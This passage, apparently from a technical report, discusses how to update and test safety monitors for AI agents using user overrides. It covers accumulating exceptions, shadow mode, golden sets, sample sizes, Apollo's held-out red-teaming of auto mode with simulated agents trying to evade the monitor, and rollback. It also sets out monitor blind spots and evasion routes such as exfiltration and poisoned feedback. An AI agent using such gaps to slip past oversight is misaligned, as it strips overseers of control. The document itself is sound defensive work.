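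The monitor tested by Luo and colleagues made better decisions when it learned during use. On a test of safety rules for web agents, its accuracy rose from 95.6% without memory to 99.1% with a memory that kept adapting. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.1%, but it depended heavily on the order of the cases. When the researchers shuffled them, accuracy averaged 72.8% and varied by about 8 points between runs. Two users' monitors could therefore behave differently after learning from the same cases in a different order.

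These experiments used fixed sets of tasks and attacks. They did not include user overrides, deliberately false feedback or a memory shared between users, so they don't show whether AGrail could learn safely from its users.

The main reason for caution is that the second model can delete checks. If it wrongly decides that an upload is legitimate, it may delete the check that would have stopped the next dangerous one. This mistake affects only one user's agents if the memory is personal, but in a shared memory, one user could cause the deletion of a check that protects everyone else. A developer could let the monitor add checks by itself but require a qualified reviewer to approve deletions.

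### What one user cannot decide

Changing the monitor only for the user who overrode it is easiest to defend when that user alone would bear the loss from a mistake, as with a personal scratch folder. It then doesn't matter that other users would have chosen differently.

Exfiltration and actions on shared systems are different because other people bear the harm. Nobody can reliably retrieve data once an outsider has a copy, and 50 overrides on a shared cluster provide no evidence that its other users agreed. The user might also be a malicious insider.

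Current products only partly follow this distinction. Codex withholds some decisions from users based on the severity of the risk, and auto mode withholds decisions about exfiltration. But a user's explicit request can lift auto mode's default block on a production deployment, even though a bad deployment would harm customers. That makes sense if the user is responsible for deployments, but the request alone doesn't establish that, so an organization should specify who may authorize them.

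One objection is that users often have the right to send data outside. A freelance programmer may own all the code in a project and want to publish it every day. If the monitor always blocks publication, the programmer will probably turn it off and lose protection against an agent publishing a password by mistake.

The monitor can accommodate this by learning a fact instead of a preference. The programmer can record that the repository is public and that they own the code. The rule against leaking confidential data stays the same, but the monitor no longer treats this code as confidential. The fact should change only how the monitor treats the data it describes. Auto mode, for instance, accepts a private repository as a destination for confidential material, but doesn't allow secrets or personal data there just because the repository is private.

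Who can confirm the fact behind an override depends on whose data is involved. Freelancers can confirm where their own code may be sent, but an administrator should confirm where employees may send a company's code. Independent users have no administrator, so the developer's built-in limits have to protect anyone else whose data the agent handles.

Some overrides justify a change for all users because they expose a mistake that doesn't depend on preferences or ownership. Suppose a monitor blocks a deletion command run with an option that makes it list the files instead of deleting them. The command is harmless on every computer where the option works that way. A reviewer can confirm this from the program's documentation and a test, and the developer can then correct the monitor for everyone. Twenty overrides of the same block would be a good reason to investigate, but they wouldn't justify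 the change without the reviewer's finding.

### Narrow exceptions also accumulate

Keeping every exception narrow does not prevent a user from collecting hundreds of them. Suppose each saved exception has a 1% chance of allowing something dangerous, and a user adds two a week. After a year the user has 104. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

1 − 0.99^104 = 65%

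Exceptions that are each reasonable for their own task can also be dangerous in combination. If one lets an agent read a customer database and another lets it upload files to a partner's storage bucket, the agent can send customer records to the partner. A reviewer who checks only the newest exception could miss this.

Convenience features can make exceptions accumulate faster. Claude Code can draft trusted entries from recent sessions on a project. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft, and accepted entries apply across the user's projects. A server that the agent needed for one client could therefore be trusted during work for another. The user can edit individual entries afterward if they notice the problem.

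Allowing only one-time overrides would stop saved exceptions from piling up, but it would bring back the interruptions that lead people to write broad allow rules. Expiry dates are a better compromise. If exceptions in the example lapsed after 30 days, the user would have about nine at a time, with about a 9% chance that at least one was dangerous. Users would have to renew the exceptions they still needed, so a developer might let reviewer-verified ones last longer.

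Saved exceptions at least remain visible. Claude Code can list a user's effective rules, point out ambiguous or redundant ones, and offer to remove rules that automatically approve destructive commands. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local settings with the organization's policy from time to time. A developer who has trained a monitor on the same decisions can't inspect or delete them one by one, because their effects are spread through the model's weights.

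An organization can also replace many personal exceptions with one that it has checked. If 30 employees have each listed the same bucket as trusted, an administrator can confirm who owns it, decide what data it may hold, and add a single entry for everyone. The employees can then delete their own entries, so the administrator has only one to remove if the bucket changes owners.

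## How to test an updated monitor before release

Reviewers can confirm that a monitor wrongly blocks a harmless command, but the developer still has to correct the mistake without creating new ones. Correct labels don't guarantee this. The filter that Ming and colleagues studied missed four times as many harmful prompts after training on difficult examples, even though the labels were correct. The developer therefore has to test each new version as a whole, in roughly this order:

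| Step | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put overrides in a queue for review | Repeated false positives | Misses, which produce no overrides |
| 2. Get adjudicated labels | Careless, mistaken and malicious overrides | Errors where the record lacks the deciding fact |
| 3. Train a candidate on some of the cases and test it on the rest | A candidate that has only memorized its examples | Problems that none of the cases contain |
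| 4. Run the candidate and the current monitor on the same traffic, with only the current one acting | Unexpected changes in ordinary work | Dangers too rare to appear during the trial |
| 5. Run the golden set | The return of known failures | Dangers that nobody has added to the set |
| 6. Release to a small share of users | Technical faults and sudden increases in blocks | Extra misses that nobody reports |
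| 7. Keep the old version ready | A bad release that would otherwise stay in use | Harm done before the developer switches back |

### Turning overrides into a candidate

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber applies most of these steps to a filter for its customer-facing agents. The filter checks whether users' requests and the agents' answers fall within each agent's job, but not the tool calls in between. Uber also mostly edits written lists of permitted and forbidden requests instead of retraining a model. The release problem is still similar, because a bad change can affect every user of an agent.

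At Uber, signs of a possible error start an investigation and never change the live filter by themselves. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) uses an AI model to update an agent's safety instructions. It similarly bars the model from changing the policy for interpreting a guard's verdicts based only on a single false positive or miss.

A developer could rank the queue of overrides by how many separate organizations dispute the same kind of block. Ranking by the number of overrides would let one busy user or one attacker push a case to the top. The queue shows only where the monitor may be too strict, so the developer also needs to audit a random sample of the actions the monitor allows.

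To label production cases, Uber first asks a stronger AI model whether each interaction was permitted, without showing it the filter's decision. Cases where the model and the filter disagree then go to independent adjudication, along with a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Skipping the human reviewers is unsafe even when an AI judge often agrees with them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which comparisons based on an AI judge's scores often showed differences that did not exist. On several measures of agreement for rating scales, the risk of such false differences was highest when agreement between the judge and humans was "almost perfect". For yes/no labels, better agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

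Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample and using their labels to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge labels 6% of all actions "dangerous". In the sample, it labels 5% "dangerous" and human reviewers label 8%. The judge's rate in the sample is 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all actions is 9%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a monitor's developer would need far more, because a sample of 15 would usually contain no dangerous actions.

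Before training, the developer has to set some cases aside for testing. Suppose 20 users override blocks on uploads to the same bucket. If ten of those cases go into the training data and ten into the test, an updated monitor could get all ten test cases right just by memorizing the bucket's name. Uber avoids this by keeping related conversations, near-duplicates and variants of the same attack on the same side of the split. It also limits how many examples come from each source.

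Uber uses a separate program to group errors and draft changes to the filter. That program cannot alter labels, approve its own draft or change the live filter, and a person reviews every version before it goes live. Without that separation, a program rewarded for reducing errors could earn its reward by relabeling them.

### Running both versions on the same traffic

Bursztein recommends comparing a new classifier with the previous one through a "dark launch", which engineers also call shadow mode. Both classify the same live traffic, but only the old one's decisions take effect. The new classifier therefore cannot block anyone's work or let a dangerous action through, and engineers can see how it handles tasks that nobody thought to put in a test set.

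*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule that flagged repeated text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. The developers' offline test, which had only four harmless cases, had not revealed the problem. They fixed the rule the same day. The checker flagged nothing in the next 26 days, so it raised no false alarms, but the trial also provided no evidence that it could catch a real fabrication in live use.

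*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. Isolated tests caught 60% of the detected problems, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. Isolated tests never revealed erratic retries, because these depended on live timing. The exact split probably wouldn't hold for monitors, but isolated tests could similarly miss that a monitor works on single commands but fails on long sessions.

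Shadow mode shows where two versions disagree but not which one is right. In the earlier example, the loosened monitor allowed 200 actions that the current one would have blocked, and 10 of them were dangerous. Reviewers who checked all 200 would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but if they checked only 20, they would see no dangerous actions about a third of the time.

Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. If the current monitor blocks an upload that the candidate would allow, the agent looks for another route, and the block affects the rest of the session. The developer can compare the two monitors' verdicts on the upload, but has no record of how the session would have gone if the upload had been allowed.

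Bursztein also suggests backtesting, which means running the new classifier on past traffic. The test can then include old incidents that may not recur during a short trial. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a candidate model continue recent conversations, estimates how often each kind of misbehavior will occur, and repeats the measurement on real traffic after release. A monitor's developer could similarly predict how many more uploads or deletions the updated monitor will allow. If the actual increase is much larger, the test traffic probably did not represent real use, and the developer should review the newly allowed actions.

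### Why agreement with users is not a safety test

OpenAI tested Codex's Auto-review on requests that its staff had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability. It shows that Auto-review would rarely interrupt people over something they would have allowed.

As a safety test, it would favor the most permissive version, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Auto-review would lose points for correctly denying a dangerous request that a person had carelessly approved.

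OpenAI measured safety separately, on synthetic cases with known dangers. These included tests of overeager actions and prompt injection, as well as a difficult set from MonitoringBench, a collection of records of agents' harmful behavior. Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the records in that set. But in real use, the first rejection might come after the harm had already happened.

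Test results also depend on which cases are included. Auto-review's 99.3% score on prompt injection excludes some kinds of attack. When OpenAI included all of them, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the score fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A developer should settle such disagreements before testing a candidate, because afterward it is tempting to dismiss the candidate's misses as not serious.

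### What belongs in a golden set

Bursztein advises building a set of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must handle correctly before launch. The set needs normal content because a monitor that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

Uber keeps three sets of test cases: a golden set of clear-cut behavior, an adversarial set of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. A candidate must meet fixed thresholds on all three. Uber runs these tests before shadow mode so that it doesn't spend effort on a live trial of a candidate that fails them.

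A total score can hide a serious failure. If an updated monitor blocks ten more doubtful web requests but allows the deletion of a production database, its score rises. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reruns all its test cases after each update to an agent and rejects the update if any case gets worse by more than a set amount, even if others improve. This protects only the behavior that the cases cover.

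A rule that strict works best for a small set of severe, unambiguous cases. If the developer applied it to thousands of cases, including debatable ones, some small loss would block almost every useful update. The developer should instead use the larger set to estimate the overall miss rate, and reviewers should look at each newly missed case.

Labels in the golden set need particular care because a wrong "safe" label there would require every future version to allow the dangerous action, while the same error in the training data may have little effect among thousands of other labels. An override should therefore enter the golden set only after adjudication, and reviewers should recheck old cases when circumstances change, for example when a trusted bucket gets a new owner.

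Apollo Research tests its monitor, Watcher Live, on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, with synthetic failures inserted into real work. Its published detection results cover the mildest actions (1 to 3 on a ten-point severity scale) and the most serious (8 to 10). Users probably override the monitor most often in the middle of the scale, where it is less clear whether to block. An updated monitor could become much more permissive there without its results at either end changing.

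### How large the set must be

Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, so its true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30% (the 95% Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for small yes/no tests). Suppose a new version missed the same nine cases and four more. Its measured miss rate would rise from 17% to 25%, but McNemar's mid-p test, which Arawjo recommends for comparing two versions on the same cases, would give a p-value of about 0.06. By the usual standard of 0.05, the developer could not rule out chance.

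To detect a rise from 17% to 22%, a developer needs many more cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number required:

cases needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ (change in miss rate)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five. If each version gets its own sample, the variance is the sum of the two versions' variances:

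0.17 × 0.83 + 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.313

cases needed = 7.85 × 0.313 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 980 for each version

If both versions face the same cases, the developer needs fewer, because neither version can do better just by getting an easier sample. The variance then equals the share of cases on which the versions differ, minus the square of the change in the miss rate. The table shows three ways in which the miss rate could rise by five percentage points:

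| Cases that only the new version misses | Cases that only the old version misses | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |

Across 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same cases required fewer cases than a standard formula for separate samples gives, by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of the same monitor may agree more often than two different models do, so comparing them may require even fewer cases. Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut for calculating how many shared cases are needed, which gives only about half the correct number for small changes.

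Several hundred shared dangerous cases are therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting a change of five points in the overall miss rate. A developer who wants to detect the same change separately for uploads, deletions and production deployments needs roughly that many of each. Cases from the same source, such as ten variants of one leaked password, provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. When Kotawala accounted for the subject of each question in a language model benchmark, the number of close comparisons that could not be reliably settled rose from four to six out of nine.

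Harmless cases are easier to collect. To detect a doubling of auto mode's false positive rate, from 0.4% to 0.8%, the developer needs about 5,800 harmless actions for each version, even if it tests the two versions on different actions. Anthropic's test used 10,000 real tool calls, more than the number needed for one version.

Collecting hundreds of real dangerous actions could take years, so most developers will have to rely on synthetic ones. They can use these to check whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same test. But auto mode missed synthetic leaks only a third as often as real overeager actions, so a large synthetic set could give a precise but wrong estimate of how often a monitor misses real dangerous actions. Developers should also keep the smaller set of real cases and report its results separately.

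Repeated testing makes any golden set less reliable. A version that is five points worse still has a 20% chance of passing a test with 80% power. If a developer tests five such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer who reuses the same cases also gradually fits the monitor to them. Anthropic tuned auto mode's first stage on the same 52 overeager actions it used to report the results, so the published miss rates may be too low.

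### Apollo's held-out test of auto mode

A developer can reduce this problem by letting outsiders keep some of the cases secret. Apollo Research did this in a two-week trial of auto mode, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. The trial also used existing monitoring benchmarks and simulated agents that deliberately tried to get past the monitor (Apollo Research, *Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026).

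Apollo first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and suggested improvements. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reported that, on this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The overall drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, covers both the secret attacks and the ones Apollo had shared. Suppose the secret set contained 1,000 attacks and the old version missed 120. The new version would catch 60 of those, but it would miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught. Its total would be about 78 misses, or 8%. So most of the improvement probably extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

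A rule against losing any earlier catch would have blocked the update in this example, even though the update prevented more than three times as many misses as it caused. A developer should still examine each lost catch, because 18 missed password uploads would be a good reason to delay the release, while 18 missed changes to temporary files might not be.

The trial tested only one update. Apollo plans further campaigns when new versions of a monitor ship, since developers can update a monitor without releasing a new AI model. A tester would need new secret attacks each time. Otherwise, the developer could gradually learn what the old attacks contained by seeing which versions did well.

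### Releasing to a few users and keeping a way back

Uber first lets a new version block requests in a limited release. A limited release can reveal problems that shadow mode cannot, such as users who abandon a task after a block. It also limits how many people a mistake affects.

A limited release reveals few of a monitor's misses, however. Suppose the loosened monitor from the earlier example, with 27 misses per 100,000 actions instead of 17, goes to users whose agents take a million actions. It allows about 100 extra dangerous actions. If people report 1% of misses, the developer learns of only about one of them. Overrides also fall, so the release looks like a success, as OpenAI's small test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did. The developer should therefore base the decision to expand a release on reviewers' checks of newly allowed actions as well as on users' reactions.

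The developer also needs a quick way to restore the old version. Uber stores each version of its filter's rules as a separate, unchanging file, so it can restore an earlier one without redeploying the rest of the system. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully restore the old GPT-4o, but it reduced the harm sooner by changing the model's standing instructions. A monitor's developer could prepare a similar stopgap, such as strict rules that apply until the old version is back.

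Restoring the old monitor can't retrieve data that has already leaked, and it may not cancel permissions granted under the faulty one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design for managing networks of agents that revokes all access tokens and spending or action limits issued under a faulty policy. A monitor's developer should also cancel session approvals that relied on the faulty version. The developer should keep records from that period out of the training data until reviewers have checked them, because some dangerous actions will have run without anyone complaining.

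### Whether tightening needs less review than loosening

In the AAM/5C model, two people must approve a change that gives agents more freedom before it takes effect. But one person can restrict agents immediately and notify others afterward, using only powers the existing policy already provides. The stated reason is that refusing an action "creates no new security risk". The restriction then goes through the ordinary approval process.

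Requiring review only for changes that loosen the monitor makes sense because users complain within hours when a monitor becomes too strict, but nobody may notice that it has become too permissive until it has caused harm. This rule also counteracts permissive drift, since overrides alone can then never loosen the monitor.

Blocking an action is not always safe. A monitor that stops an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, and blocking an urgent security fix leaves a system exposed. If the monitor blocks too much, users may also turn it off.

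Tightening a monitor can also do harm by blocking many more legitimate actions. In Uber's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to the refined list of permitted ones reduced the share of unacceptable messages the filter allowed from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. If an agent monitor's error rates changed by the same amounts, then among 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, it would catch about 3 more dangerous actions and block about 4,600 more harmless ones.

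Attackers could also exploit a monitor that automatically became stricter after reports of missed dangers. A software company, for example, could file false reports about a rival's tool until agents everywhere refused to use it. Bursztein warns that people will use any feedback system to attack legitimate content, and describes how a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the CNN app's ranking. Capping each reporter's influence would help, but an organized group could get around the caps. Bursztein therefore advises against linking feedback directly to penalties.

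A safer rule would let one authorized person tighten the monitor immediately after confirming an incident. The restriction should cover only the dangerous kind of action and expire after a few days unless a reviewer renews it. For example, that person could temporarily block uploads to one compromised server, but not all uploads. The developer should also set a deadline for reviewing requests to loosen the monitor, or restrictions will accumulate faster than anyone removes them.

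The exception for tightening should apply only to changes that can only add blocks, such as a new deny rule. Retraining can also remove them. Anthropic meant to make auto mode stricter against Apollo's attacks, yet the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. A retrained monitor therefore needs the full set of tests even when its developer intends only to make it stricter.
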